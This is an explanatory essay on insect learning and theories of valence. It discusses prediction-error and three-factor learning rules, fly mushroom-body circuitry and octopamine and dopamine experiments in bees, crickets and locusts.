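# Insect learning and the minimum architecture for valence

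## What does it mean to explain valence as an error signal?

Valence is the positive or negative quality of a mental state, such as the pleasantness of a sweet taste or the unpleasantness of a burn. Several theories explain it through learning. An animal that learns from reward and punishment compares what it receives with what it predicted. These theories identify valence with the result of this comparison, so an outcome is pleasant when it is better than predicted and unpleasant when it is worse.

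Computing a learning error takes a single subtraction. A fruit fly learns to avoid a smell that came with an electric shock, using a few thousand neurons and the chemical dopamine. If valence is a kind of learning error, the fly probably has the machinery for it, and so might a computer program a dozen lines long. One can conclude either that valence is very common or that the theory leaves something out. Experiments on flies can help decide between these conclusions, because researchers can switch single types of neuron on or off in a living fly and watch what it does.

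### Three senses of valence

The word "valence" has at least three meanings. Behavioural valence is the tendency of a stimulus, or of a neuron's activity, to cause approach or avoidance. Felt valence is the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a conscious experience. Functional valence is a state with the causal role of pleasantness or unpleasantness, whether or not anyone feels it.

Theorists partly disagree about what that causal role includes. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams 2026), a philosophical paper about language models, lists the features that most of them accept. The state is positive or negative and comes in degrees. It occurs at a particular time, as when the pain of a stubbed toe rises sharply and then subsides, unlike a stored belief that stubbing toes is bad. Events in the body or the world cause it fairly predictably. A positive state motivates the animal to continue or repeat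 what it is doing, a negative state motivates it to stop or withdraw, and stronger states motivate it more strongly. Knowing that one has got what one wanted is not enough, since a person can satisfy a strong desire and feel little pleasure. Williams regards functional valence as necessary but not sufficient for sentience, the capacity for pleasant or unpleasant experience.

Neuroscientists who write about valence usually measure behaviour. In *Mushroom body output neurons encode valence and guide memory-based action selection*, Aso, Sitaraman and colleagues (2014) studied the mushroom body, the paired structure in the insect brain where smells and other cues become linked to reward and punishment. They bred flies in which red light activates chosen output neurons of this structure, put about twenty at a time into a dark circular arena, and lit two of its four quadrants red. The score was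 the number of flies in the lit quadrants minus the number in the dark ones, divided by the total, so +1 means every fly was in the light and −1 means none was. Activating some types of neuron attracted flies to the light, and activating others repelled them. Aso and colleagues call this result "behavioral valence" and define valence itself as "positive or negative survival value", so neither term refers to a feeling.

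Other fly laboratories work similarly. In *Dopamine neurons that inform Drosophila olfactory memory have distinct, acute functions* (2024), valence is the average difference in light preference between test flies and control flies. In *Circuits for integrating learned and innate valences in the insect brain* (2021), a larva's neuron counts as positive-valence if activating it suppresses turning and promotes approach. Christie, Dadyala and colleagues (2025) set a stricter test in *From perception to valence*. A neuron assigns valence to a taste if the normal response depends on it, activating it produces the response, silencing it leaves the fly able to tell tastes apart, and its activity can override the taste's usual appeal. They found a pair of neurons, named fox, whose activation made flies take more sips of bitter quinine. This test comes closer to functional valence, and some of the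 paper's terms ("hedonic", "rewarding") suggest feeling, but the data are sips, positions and learned preferences.

Work on mammals has the same limit. Tye (2018), in *Neural Circuit Motifs in Valence Processing*, defines valence as the sign of an internal state, positive if it supports approach and negative if it supports avoidance, and adds that nobody can reliably measure the subjective experience of emotion even in humans. Researchers on human emotion tend to use the word for the feeling itself. In an informal survey that offered affective scientists five characterisations of valence, 79% chose "a subjective feeling of good or bad", and *We (Still!) Need to Talk About Valence* (2023) urges everyone in the field to define the term explicitly. A reader who assumes the majority's meaning will take a fly paper to be making a claim about pleasure when the experiment measured where flies stood.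 Inferring a negative state from avoidance also needs an argument. Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, point out that avoidance can come from fear, from learning, from the detection of tissue damage or from the way a reflex is built.

### Learning from errors

Error theories of valence borrow their mathematics from the study of classical conditioning, the kind of learning that Ivan Pavlov made famous with dogs. An animal meets a neutral cue, such as a smell, and then an outcome that matters to it, such as sugar or a shock. After some repetitions it responds to the cue alone. The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner described the process with a short update rule:

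V becomes V + a(r − V)

Here V is the outcome the cue predicts, r is the outcome received, and a is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the signed prediction error, the outcome received minus the outcome predicted. Suppose a smell predicts nothing at first, sugar worth r = 1 always follows it, and a = 0.5.

| Trial | Prediction before | Error | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|
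| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

The sugar is the same on every trial, but the error halves each time, so learning slows as the sugar becomes less surprising. If the experimenter now withholds the sugar, r is 0 and the error is −0.875. The signal is strongly negative even though nothing harmful has happened to the animal. This quantity appeals to theorists of emotion because it behaves somewhat as delight and disappointment do.

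A teaching signal is any signal that makes synapses (the connections between neurons) change, and an error is only one kind. A simpler learner could use the reward itself, so its teaching signal would be 1 on every trial in the table. Blocking can distinguish the two kinds of signal. In the full Rescorla-Wagner model, the prediction is the sum over all cues present. If a second smell joins the first after trial 3, the two together predict 0.875, the error is 0.125, and the second smell gains a prediction of only 0.0625. On its own it would have gained 0.5. The first smell has blocked learning about the second because it already predicted most of the reward. If the teaching signal carried only the reward, the second smell would gain as much as it would on its own.

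The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats a whole trial as one event. The temporal-difference error, from the branch of computer science known as reinforcement learning, does the same job moment by moment:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the future reward predicted in the present situation, V(s′) is the prediction in the next situation, and γ, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. Suppose an animal has learned that a smell leads to sugar worth 1, and γ = 0.9. When the smell appears unexpectedly, there is no reward yet, but the prediction rises from 0 to 1, so δ is 0.9. When the sugar follows, the reward of 1 cancels the prediction of 1 and δ is 0, so the positive signal has moved from the sugar to the smell.

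In a brain, a prediction such as V can reside in the strength of synapses, and learning then consists in changing that strength, which neuroscientists call synaptic plasticity. The classic account, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, makes the change depend on the joint activity of the neurons on either side. Frémaux and Gerstner (2016), in *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules*, explain what such a rule lacks: it contains no information about reward, punishment or success, and so cannot favour a useful change over a useless one. Neuromodulators can supply that information. These are chemicals, dopamine and (in insects) octopamine among them, that change how neurons respond or learn, often across many synapses at once. With a modulatory signal M added, the rule becomes a three-factor rule:

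change in synapse = learning rate × presynaptic activity × postsynaptic activity × M

If any factor is zero, the product is zero and the synapse doesn't change. *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* (Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues, 2018) describes how the rule can work when the reward is delayed. Neurons fire within milliseconds, but a reward may come seconds later. When the two neurons are active together, they leave a temporary mark on the synapse, called an eligibility trace, which doesn't change the synapse's strength by itself and soon fades. If M arrives before the trace is gone, the strength changes in proportion to M. A negative M reverses the direction of the change, and a brain could use one modulator for positive M and another for negative M.

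The rule does not specify what M stands for, and Gerstner and colleagues list reward, punishment, surprise and novelty as candidates. Error-driven learning is the special case in which M is a prediction error. *Action-modulated midbrain dopamine activity arises from distributed control policies* (Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar, 2022) describes this case in the mammalian brain, with δ as the third factor. It also adds a second term to the dopamine signal, for how unusual the animal's action was, because δ alone does not account for the dopamine activity that accompanies movement. A researcher who has shown that an insect synapse follows a three-factor rule therefore still has to show that the third factor is an error signal.

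Mammalian dopamine is the model case for explaining valence as an error signal. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues reported that dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire above their baseline when a reward is better than predicted, at baseline when it is as predicted, and below baseline when it is worse. This computation may need very little tissue. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) reports that Naoshige Uchida's group at Harvard stimulated one type of neuron in the mouse striatum, a region beneath the cortex, and saw dopamine neurons respond with a burst followed by a delayed inhibition. Because of the delay, the dopamine neurons subtract the earlier signal from the current one, which gives roughly a temporal-difference error. The effect appeared even in untrained mice. Uchida's result does not rule out a rival account, in which dopamine marks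 whether a meaningful event has a causal link to a recent one.

### The sufficiency claim

The strongest claim based on these ideas is that any system in which a signed error signal drives learning has valence. Berg (2026), in *Why Learning Requires Feeling*, defends this claim for felt valence, which on this view "just is goal-relative prediction error" described from the inside. Berg restricts the claim to systems that learn. A thermostat compares the temperature with a target, but its responses never change, so on this view it feels nothing. A learner in Berg's sense has goals, chooses actions, evaluates the outcomes and changes its later behaviour in response. The one-line update rule above does not choose anything, but a program with a few more lines that pick the option with the higher V would meet all four conditions. Berg accepts this consequence and attributes to simple reinforcement-learning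 programs a minimal consciousness like that of simple organisms. Such systems also exist outside simulations. *SpikeAEC* (2026) describes a controller for mobile robots built on neuromodulated three-factor learning.

The strength of the claim depends on the sense of valence. For behavioural valence, it is nearly trivial, since a system that learns to seek what was rewarded will approach it. For functional valence, it is a substantial hypothesis that experiments can address. For felt valence, it is the philosophical claim that the feeling and the error signal are identical, and whether Berg's arguments can support it is a question for later.

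It is also somewhat unclear which error is meant. Berg gives the temporal-difference formula, but also says that an agent that expects a large penalty and receives it is in a negative state, because the outcome thwarts its goal. In the formula, that agent's error is about zero. So "goal-relative prediction error" sometimes means distance from what the agent predicted and sometimes distance from what it wants. An insect whose dopamine neurons signal punishment without subtracting the expected punishment might satisfy the second reading but not the first. *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (2026) lists related proposals that instead tie valence to how fast errors shrink relative to the expected rate, or to changes in an agent's confidence in its own model of action.

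Human data do not settle whether valence follows prediction error. *Reward Prediction Errors, Not Expectations Or Outcomes, Drive Emotional Valence* reports the finding stated in its title, but Parr (2026), in *Affect, Learning, and Choice*, found initial evidence from conditioning experiments that valence follows the value of a stimulus and not its power to reinforce. The two views differ over a fully predicted reward. When sugar arrives exactly as expected, the prediction error is zero, so the first view implies that the sugar should bring no pleasure at that moment, while the second allows that it still can.

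No experiment on a fly will show directly whether the fly feels anything. Experiments on insects can still test parts of the claim, starting with whether those parts occur together in a small brain. If a fly's dopamine neurons turn out to signal rewards and punishments without subtracting what the fly expected, then the fly is not an error-driven learner, and the strict form of the sufficiency claim does not apply to it.

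When Christie and colleagues activated the fox neurons while blocking a group of dopamine neurons, the flies no longer learned to like the accompanying smell, but they still ate more. At least in that circuit, the signal that drives learning is separable from the signal that makes a fly eat. If the causal role of pleasantness includes driving both learning and eating, an error signal alone fills only part of that role.

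The last thing to look for is behaviour that resembles a mood. Berg cites a proposal by Eldar and colleagues that mood is a running average of recent reward prediction errors. If that is right, an insect that computes such errors needs only to keep a slowly changing average of them to have an affect-like state. Such a state lasts and changes behaviour across situations as a mood would, whether or not the insect feels it. A run of unexpectedly good outcomes should then make a bee more likely to treat an ambiguous cue as promising, and a run of unexpectedly bad ones should make it warier. Researchers have tried the judgement bias test, which checks for this effect, on bees and flies.

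## How does an insect learn that a smell is good or bad?

A fruit fly learns to avoid a smell that came with a shock and to approach one that came with sugar. Both kinds of learning use much the same mechanism, but in different parts of the mushroom body. Researchers can name and count the neurons that carry out most of the steps from the smell to the response.

### From the antenna to the output neurons

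A smell first excites sensory neurons on the fly's antennae. Most of these neurons make only one type of odour receptor, and all the neurons with the same receptor send their fibres to the same glomerulus, a small knot of tissue. The fly has 51 glomeruli for smell. About 150 projection neurons carry the signal from the glomeruli to the lateral horn, which contributes to innate responses, and to the mushroom body, where the fly learns.

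In the mushroom body, the signal reaches the Kenyon cells, small neurons that each respond to few smells. *The connectome of the adult Drosophila mushroom body provides insights into function* (Li, Lindsey and colleagues, 2020) maps the neurons and synapses of one fly's mushroom body using electron microscopy, and reports 1,927 Kenyon cells on the right side of the brain. Each Kenyon cell receives input from a mostly random combination of about six projection neurons and fires only when several of them are active together. A large inhibitory neuron further reduces the activity of all the Kenyon cells.

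As a result, a smell that excites many projection neurons excites few Kenyon cells, and this small set of active cells works as a label for the smell. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* (Parnas, Manoim and Lin, 2024) cites experiments in which odours activated on average 59% of projection neurons but only 6% of Kenyon cells. When experimenters remove the inhibition, more Kenyon cells respond to each smell, and flies become worse at learning to tell similar smells apart.

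The label has no behavioural valence until it reaches the 15 compartments along the fibres of the Kenyon cells. Each compartment is a stretch of these fibres with its own output neurons and its own supply of dopamine. *The neuronal architecture of the mushroom body provides a logic* describes 20 types of dopamine neuron, each supplying one or two compartments. Few output neurons carry the result to the rest of the brain. Aso and colleagues counted 34 on each side, of 21 types, and Li and colleagues added 12 types that also receive input from outside the mushroom body. Some output neurons receive far more of the label than others, since the number of Kenyon cells connected to each type ranges from 122 to 1,694.

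The mushroom body that Li and colleagues mapped has 158 dopamine neurons, nearly all in two clusters. The PPL1 cluster mainly signals punishment and has six types of neuron, with one cell of each type on each side of the brain. The PAM cluster mainly signals reward and has 15 types, with 3 to 26 cells each. Dopamine usually weakens the active synapses in the compartment where it is released. PPL1 neurons supply compartments whose output neurons promote approach, so a punishment reduces the fly's tendency to approach a smell. PAM neurons supply compartments whose output neurons promote avoidance, so a reward reduces the fly's tendency to avoid a smell.

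### One trial with a shock

Huang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine-mediated interactions between short- and long-term memory dynamics*, held flies in place on a small ball that they could turn by walking. In each training bout, a fly smelled one odour for 30 seconds while it received pulses of electric shock, and a second odour without shock. In all, the researchers recorded electrical impulses in the brains of more than 500 flies. Shocks increased firing in three of the five types of PPL1 neuron studied. Sugar reduced firing in those three types and a fourth.

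While the PPL1 neurons fire, the smell also makes a few Kenyon cells fire, and calcium flows into the endings of their fibres. The PPL1 neurons release dopamine in the same place, but mostly not directly onto the synapses. Takemura, Aso and colleagues (2017), in *A connectome of a learning and memory center*, mapped three compartments and found that only 6% of the synapses from Kenyon cells onto output neurons receive a direct synapse from a dopamine neuron. Dopamine probably spreads through the whole compartment and reaches active and inactive Kenyon cells alike. If it weakened every synapse it reached, one shock would make the fly avoid every smell.

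Chemistry inside the Kenyon cells prevents this. Dopamine binds to a receptor on their endings, Dop1R1, which activates Rutabaga, an enzyme that produces the messenger molecule cyclic AMP. Calcium also stimulates the enzyme, so a fibre that receives dopamine while carrying the smell signal makes far more cyclic AMP than one that receives dopamine alone. The cyclic AMP is thought to make the fibre release less transmitter onto the output neuron. After the trial, the same smell excites the approach-promoting output neuron less. This change depends on the Kenyon cell and the dopamine. It usually doesn't require activity in the output neuron, though some evidence suggests that it does.

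*Innate and learned odor-guided behaviors utilize distinct molecular signaling pathways* reports that the same dopamine neurons, receptor and output neuron also adjust an innate response to odours according to the fly's internal state. That adjustment needs no learning and works through a different enzyme, ACXD, which may not respond to calcium at all. Two circuits with identical wiring could therefore differ in whether they learn, depending on whether their enzyme responds to calcium.

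Rutabaga is an imperfect detector, because dopamine alone makes it produce some cyclic AMP. Parnas and colleagues describe two further safeguards. A synapse weakens only if the Kenyon cell is electrically active while the cyclic AMP is being produced. Active Kenyon cells also inhibit their neighbours through a receptor that reduces both calcium and cyclic AMP. Flies without that receptor learn to avoid the odour paired with shock, but they also avoid an odour that activates an almost entirely different set of Kenyon cells.

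The standard account has gaps. *Dopamine-Dependent Plasticity Is Heterogeneously Expressed by Presynaptic Calcium Activity* reports that after pairing with dopamine, calcium signals fall at some endings of a Kenyon cell and rise at others, even on the same fibre. The weakening that experimenters see in the output neuron is therefore a net effect. The account also fails to explain trace conditioning, in which the smell ends some time before the shock begins. According to *Trace Conditioning in Drosophila Induces Associative Plasticity in Mushroom Body Kenyon Cells*, flies still learn even though calcium has returned to its resting level before the shock, and this kind of learning doesn't need Rutabaga. The mechanism proposed in the paper is speculative.

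*Visualization of learning-induced synaptic plasticity in output neurons* reports that a single pairing of smell and shock reduces the input to one output neuron, γ1pedc>α/β, and makes flies avoid the smell. After six pairings of shock with an attractive odour, Huang and colleagues found weaker responses in that neuron and in one other type for about an hour, and in a third type, α3, for more than a day. When they blocked the output of α3, flies remembered normally after five minutes but poorly after three hours, so the training leaves several memories that fade at different speeds.

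Researchers can also teach flies to avoid a smell without using a shock. In the experiments for *Three Dopamine Pathways Induce Aversive Odor Memories with Different Stability*, they gave selected dopamine neurons an ion channel that opens with warmth, and warmed the flies while they smelled an odour. The flies later avoided that odour. The most sensitive group of neurons produced a detectable memory at 27°C and a much stronger one as the temperature rose, while two other groups needed 28°C and 30°C. These results show that dopamine is sufficient to give a smell negative functional valence without any injury or sensation of shock, and that the signal comes in degrees, as theorists expect of pleasantness and unpleasantness.

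### The balance between approach and avoidance

Sugar instead excites PAM neurons, whose dopamine weakens synapses onto output neurons that promote avoidance. One group of these output neurons, M4/6, responds less to a smell once the fly has learned to associate it with sugar. In *Activity of Defined Mushroom Body Output Neurons Underlies Learned Olfactory Behavior*, Owald, Felsenberg and colleagues (2015) tested whether a weaker response is enough to change behaviour. They blocked the M4/6 neurons in untrained flies, and the flies approached an odour they would otherwise have avoided. Activating the neurons with light made flies move away.

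Sugar memories depend on the same receptor in the same cells. *Reward signal in a recurrent circuit drives appetitive long-term memory formation* reports that flies with less Dop1R1 in one class of Kenyon cells formed poor long-term memories of sugar, while reducing the receptor in the output neuron had no significant effect. Dop1R1 thus helps a fly learn that a smell is good or that it is bad, depending on which compartment receives the dopamine.

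A model with one approach output and one avoidance output, like the simplified scheme in *The Making of Long-Lasting Memories*, shows how this works in numbers. Suppose a smell activates 120 of 2,000 Kenyon cells, or 6%, and each active cell adds 1 unit of drive to each output. The fly's response to the smell depends on the difference:

balance = drive to approach output − drive to avoidance output

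Suppose also that one pairing with dopamine halves the strength of the active synapses in the compartment that receives it.

| History of the smell | Approach | Avoidance | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| One pairing with shock | 60 | 120 | −60 |
| One pairing with sugar | 120 | 60 | +60 |
| One pairing with each | 60 | 60 | 0 |

After the shock, the fly avoids the smell because the approach output no longer cancels the avoidance output, which responds as it did before.

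The example also shows how sparse labels keep a fly from avoiding unrelated smells. If a second smell activates a random 6% of the Kenyon cells, it shares about 7 of its 120 cells with the smell paired with shock. Each shared cell has lost half a unit of approach, so the second smell has a balance of about −3.5, and the fly hardly avoids it. If Kenyon cells responded as densely as projection neurons do, two smells would share about 59% of their active cells, and 59% of the learned avoidance would carry over to the second smell. Real labels overlap more when the smells are similar, which lets a fly treat two slightly different samples of the same fruit alike.

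In the last row of the table, a smell that the fly has met with both shock and sugar has the same balance as a smell it has never met, although both sets of synapses have lost half their strength. The Rescorla-Wagner rule keeps a single signed prediction, V, for each cue, whereas the fly keeps at least two separate quantities and combines them later. Its behavioural valence can therefore be zero for different reasons, and an experimenter who only watches where the fly walks cannot tell them apart.

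*Neural circuit mechanisms for transforming learned olfactory valences into wind-oriented movement* identifies one place where signals from the mushroom body's output neurons are combined. A cluster of neurons downstream of the mushroom body makes the fly turn into the wind, which helps it find the source of a smell. These neurons receive inhibition from output neurons in reward-memory compartments and excitation from output neurons in punishment-memory compartments. After sugar training, the inhibition weakens, so the smell excites them more and the fly steers upwind. Blocking them impaired the memory for sugar. The actual balance involves many more than two inputs, and Aso and colleagues found that activating different output neurons together has combined effects on behaviour.

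The route from smell to action also includes feedback. In *The Connectome and the Quest for the Functional Logic*, Lazar and Zhou (2026) argue that the forward pathway is much smaller than the feedback surrounding it, and that models of the fly should start from the feedback. For example, output neurons connect back to dopamine neurons, so what the fly has learned can alter the next teaching signal.

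A fly's own movement can produce a teaching signal. In *Action, valence, dopamine*, Amin (2025) activated neurons that make flies walk backwards while the flies smelled an odour. The walking engaged punishing dopamine neurons, and the flies later avoided the odour, but only if they had been able to move. The neurons that trigger backward walking also help carry out learned avoidance, so backing away from a smell can maintain the aversion to it. An animal that always avoids a smell it associates with shock never gets shocked again, and without some such feedback the absence of shock might teach it that the smell is safe.

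### When the smell follows the shock

If synapses could only weaken, repeated shocks in the numerical example would cut the approach drive from 120 to 60, then 30, then 15, until the fly had little synaptic strength left to lose. Synapses also need a way to recover or grow, and one such way depends on the order of events.

*Event Timing in Associative Learning* describes experiments in which flies smelled one odour alone and another close in time to a series of electric shocks. The experimenters varied the interval between odour onset and shock onset across groups. They swapped the two odours for half of each group, so that a natural preference for one could not explain the result. Flies avoided an odour that came before the shock and approached one that came after it. Researchers call this learned approach relief learning, because the odour predicts the end of the shock. Vogt, Yarali and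 Tanimoto (2015), in *Reversing Stimulus Timing in Visual Conditioning Leads to Memories with Opposite Valence*, found the same reversal with visual cues, so it isn't limited to smell.

A second dopamine receptor, Dop1R2, appears to be responsible. When dopamine binds to it, the Kenyon cell produces IP3, a messenger that acts on a calcium channel inside the cell. If the smell triggers a rise in calcium after this, the channel releases a further burst of calcium from the cell's internal store, but it releases less if the smell comes first. According to Parnas and colleagues, this burst probably strengthens the synapse onto the output neuron. A smell that follows a shock therefore excites the approach-promoting neuron more than before.

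The same dopamine neuron can help make one smell repulsive and another attractive, depending on timing. Its firing therefore has no fixed effect on what the fly learns, though "punishment neuron" is a convenient name for it. Amin showed the importance of timing by activating a single type of PPL1 neuron in place of the shock. When Amin reduced the neuron's dopamine, either with a drug or by lowering the level of the enzyme that makes it, the influence of timing became broader and weaker.

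The term "relief" implies more than the data support. People often feel better when a pain stops, and a prediction-error theorist could describe the end of a shock as better than predicted. But the fly's synapses can produce the same behaviour through the order in which two chemicals arrive, without any neuron subtracting a prediction.

Order also seems to help flies separate similar smells. Parnas and colleagues describe an experiment in which flies were punished artificially, by activating dopamine neurons, with an odour A but not with a similar odour A′. The flies avoided A′ when the alternative was an unrelated odour, but preferred it when the alternative was A. The likely explanation involves Kenyon cells that fire when a smell ends. During training these cells fired after the dopamine, which strengthened their synapses onto approach-promoting neurons. When a fly walks out of A and into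 A′, the cells fire and promote approach to A′, so the same odour can repel or attract a fly depending on what it smelled a moment earlier.

Some dopamine neurons also release nitric oxide. Over about ten minutes, the nitric oxide strengthens the synapses that the dopamine weakened, which promotes forgetting.

### Octopamine in bees, flies and crickets

Much of the early evidence that activity in one neuron can substitute for a reward came from honeybees and involved octopamine, the invertebrate counterpart of noradrenaline. A hungry bee held in a small tube extends its proboscis, or tongue, when sugar water touches its antennae. If a puff of odour comes shortly before the sugar, the bee often extends its proboscis to the odour alone after just one pairing.

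Hammer searched for the neuron that carries the sugar signal and studied VUMmx1, a single cell with its body beneath the bee's gullet and branches on both sides of the brain. Menzel (2022) reviews the findings in *In Search for the Retrievable Memory Trace in an Insect Brain*. Sugar makes VUMmx1 fire for a long time. When Hammer presented an odour and then passed current into the cell instead of giving sugar, the bee learned to respond to the odour. It did not learn if the current came before the odour. After normal training, VUMmx1 responds more to the learned odour and less to sugar that the odour predicts. These changes are relevant to whether the cell signals an error.

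This is strong evidence that VUMmx1 can fill a reward's role in learning, but weaker evidence that it does so alone, because it belongs to a group of ten similar neurons, six of which send branches to the same brain regions. The role of octopamine is also partly an inference, and *Roles of octopaminergic and dopaminergic neurons in appetitive and aversive memory recall* calls VUMmx1 a "putative" octopamine neuron. Blocking octopamine receptors in bees impairs learning about sugar, which supports the inference.

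*Aversive Learning in Honeybees Revealed by the Olfactory Conditioning* showed that bees can learn to associate an odour with an electric shock, and later reviews attribute this learning to dopamine. In the same study, 40 bees received six shocks in between trials with sugar. They learned about the sugar just as well as 40 other bees that received no shocks, which suggests that learning from punishment and learning from reward are fairly independent.

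Researchers at first found the same division in flies, with octopamine for sugar and dopamine for shock, but later experiments revised this. Mizunami and Matsumoto (2017), in *Roles of Octopamine and Dopamine Neurons for Mediating Appetitive and Aversive Signals*, explain that octopamine neurons in the fly receive the sweet taste of sugar and relay it to dopamine neurons, which then carry the reward signal to the mushroom body. Dopamine makes the final change in learning about both reward and punishment.

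Mizunami and Matsumoto kept crickets without water for three days, then let them smell an odour for three seconds before a drop of water or of strong salt solution touched their mouths. The crickets usually learned to prefer the odour that came with water and to avoid the one that came with salt. Drugs that block octopamine receptors prevented learning about water but not about salt, and drugs that block dopamine receptors did the reverse.

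This result could reasonably be doubted, because work on bees had shown that two of the octopamine blockers also affect a dopamine receptor, so the drugs might have hidden a role for dopamine in reward. The fly experiments had also mostly used sugar, and perhaps dopamine signals sugar but not water. The group therefore produced crickets without the gene for Dop1, a dopamine receptor. These crickets didn't learn about salt, but they learned normally about both water and sugar. Since a cricket that grows up without a receptor might develop abnormally, the researchers then reduced the activity of individual receptor genes in adults. Reducing an octopamine receptor abolished only reward learning, and reducing Dop1 abolished only punishment learning. In flies, both kinds of learning need their version of Dop1.

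Crickets given the blocking drugs still drank water eagerly and drew back from salt, so the chemicals they needed to learn about these outcomes were not necessary for responding to them. But the crickets did need these chemicals to use what they had learned. A trained cricket given an octopamine blocker before the test no longer responded to the odour paired with water, and it responded again once the drug had worn off. In flies, however, blocking the output of dopamine neurons did not disturb the recall of a shock memory.

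In all three insects, a signal for the smell and a signal for the outcome arrive together, reward and punishment travel through largely separate channels, and the pairing changes how the insect later responds to the smell. The chemistry and the places where the signals meet vary more. VUMmx1 connects to the bee's smell pathway in the antennal lobe (where the glomeruli are), at the input to the mushroom body and in the lateral horn, whereas the fly's dopamine neurons act mainly on the outputs of the Kenyon cells. Menzel concludes that the bee may have an additional reward circuit, although nobody has tested whether the matching neurons in flies contribute to reward learning.

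Neither dopamine nor octopamine has a fixed valence. Dopamine signals only punishment in crickets, but it signals both reward and punishment in flies. Even a single punishment neuron in a fly can make a smell attractive if the smell comes after the neuron fires. To know what a neuromodulator does in a particular insect, a researcher has to find out which synapses it reaches and when.

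## Do these synapses follow a three-factor rule, and does such a rule always carry valence?

At the output synapses of the fly's mushroom body, a three-factor rule would depend on the activity of the Kenyon cell, the activity of the output neuron and the amount of dopamine. The best-studied of these synapses seem to need only Kenyon cell activity and dopamine to change, whereas similar synapses in the locust need all three factors. Whether a rule carries valence depends less on the number of factors than on what the modulator represents. Other synapses in the fly change by almost the same rule but are involved only in tracking the direction the fly is facing.

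### Two factors in the fly

In *Heterosynaptic Plasticity Underlies Aversive Olfactory Learning in Drosophila*, Hige, Aso and colleagues (2015) paired an odour with the activation of selected dopamine neurons. The pairing weakened the synapses that carry the odour's signal to the output neurons, but only if the two events came in the right order. Glenn Turner, a co-author, put the average drop in synaptic strength at around 80% (Medical Xpress, 2015). But an odour also makes the output neurons fire, so pairing alone does not show whether their firing contributes to the weakening.

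The output neuron need not fire for its synapses from Kenyon cells to weaken, as Yamada, Davidson and Hige (2024) showed in *Cyclic nucleotide-induced bidirectional long-term synaptic plasticity in Drosophila mushroom body*. They gave a light-sensitive channel to a random 3–7% of one class of Kenyon cells, roughly the share that responds to a typical odour. They then removed the brain and recorded from γ1pedc>α/β, the output neuron that responds less to a smell after one pairing with shock. Their electrode held this neuron at a constant voltage and filled it with a drug that blocks the channels it needs for firing. For one minute they activated the Kenyon cells with flashes of light and puffed dopamine onto the synapses. The currents that the Kenyon cells caused in the output neuron fell by about 55% and stayed low for at least 17 minutes. Neither light nor dopamine alone changed the currents.

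Two further measurements indicate that the change occurs in the Kenyon cell. Yamada and colleagues gave pairs of light flashes and found that, after training, the second response was larger relative to the first. This usually means that the sending neuron releases less transmitter at the first flash. *Dopamine-Dependent Plasticity Is Heterogeneously Expressed by Presynaptic Calcium Activity* reports a more direct test in living flies. After an odour had coincided with activity in certain dopamine neurons, the Kenyon cells released less acetylcholine, their transmitter, in the compartments those neurons supply, but not in a neighbouring compartment.

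Yamada and colleagues also found that dopamine raised cyclic AMP about equally in active and inactive Kenyon cells. This contradicts the standard account of how a Kenyon cell detects that smell and dopamine have coincided, in which calcium and dopamine together make the enzyme Rutabaga produce extra cyclic AMP, which then weakens the synapse. A low dose of a drug that raises cyclic AMP without dopamine did not weaken the synapses by itself, but it cut the currents by about 61% when the Kenyon cells were also active. The two signals therefore seem to combine at a later chemical step. The rule for weakening still has two factors, and so does the rule for strengthening, since the synapses slowly strengthened when the researchers combined Kenyon cell activity with activation of the nitric oxide pathway.

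Webb (2024), in *Beyond prediction error*, a review of mushroom body models, calls this kind of rule "Kandelian", because it resembles the mechanism of conditioning in the sea slug *Aplysia* that Eric Kandel's laboratory studied. Modellers often call it Hebbian or anti-Hebbian, which Webb considers misleading, since the output neuron's activity does not enter it. In its simplest form the rule is:

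change in synapse = −learning rate × Kenyon cell activity × dopamine

*A Mechanistic Model for Reward Prediction and Extinction Learning* uses nearly this rule to simulate a fly. Every synapse starts at a strength of 0.01 and loses 0.0045 times the dopamine neuron's activation on each trial in which its Kenyon cell is active. If that activation is 1, the strength falls to 0.0055 after one trial, 0.001 after two, and zero after three, since the model does not allow negative strengths.

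A second model, from *A behavioral architecture for realistic simulations of Drosophila larva locomotion and foraging*, adds an eligibility trace, a temporary mark that lets a synapse respond to a delayed reward. The trace jumps to 1 when the Kenyon cell fires and then decays exponentially. With a time constant of two seconds, dopamine that arrived two seconds late would weaken the synapse by 37% of the full amount. The Kenyon cell's firing alone sets the trace in this model, whereas the usual three-factor rule requires the neurons on both sides of the synapse to be active together.

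### Three factors in the locust

Cassenaer and Laurent (2012), in *Conditional modulation of spike-timing-dependent plasticity for olfactory learning*, found a rule in locusts that does depend on the output neuron. Without a reward, the synapses from Kenyon cells follow spike-timing-dependent plasticity. A synapse strengthens if the Kenyon cell fires up to about 25 milliseconds before the output neuron, and weakens if it fires shortly after.

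In 13 of 20 experiments, the experimenters found two groups of Kenyon cells that connect to the same output neuron. They stimulated the groups 300 milliseconds apart and made the output neuron fire within 25 milliseconds of stimulating only one group. One second later they injected a tiny amount of octopamine, and they repeated the procedure five times. The synapses from the group stimulated close to when the output neuron fired weakened, even when the same timing had strengthened them without octopamine. The synapses from the other group changed by less than 1% on average, although their Kenyon cells had also been active and the same octopamine reached them.

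A two-factor rule predicts that both groups of synapses will weaken, but only the well-timed group did. The rule could perhaps still explain this if the mark on a synapse faded very quickly, because the well-timed group fired closer to the injection. Cassenaer and Laurent therefore reversed the order of the groups in three experiments, and again only the well-timed synapses weakened.

The effect also appeared with real odours. In 16 of 18 tests, an output neuron responded less to an odour after the experimenters had paired that odour with octopamine. When they paired octopamine with one of three odours, the responses to the other two hardly changed until they paired those with it too.

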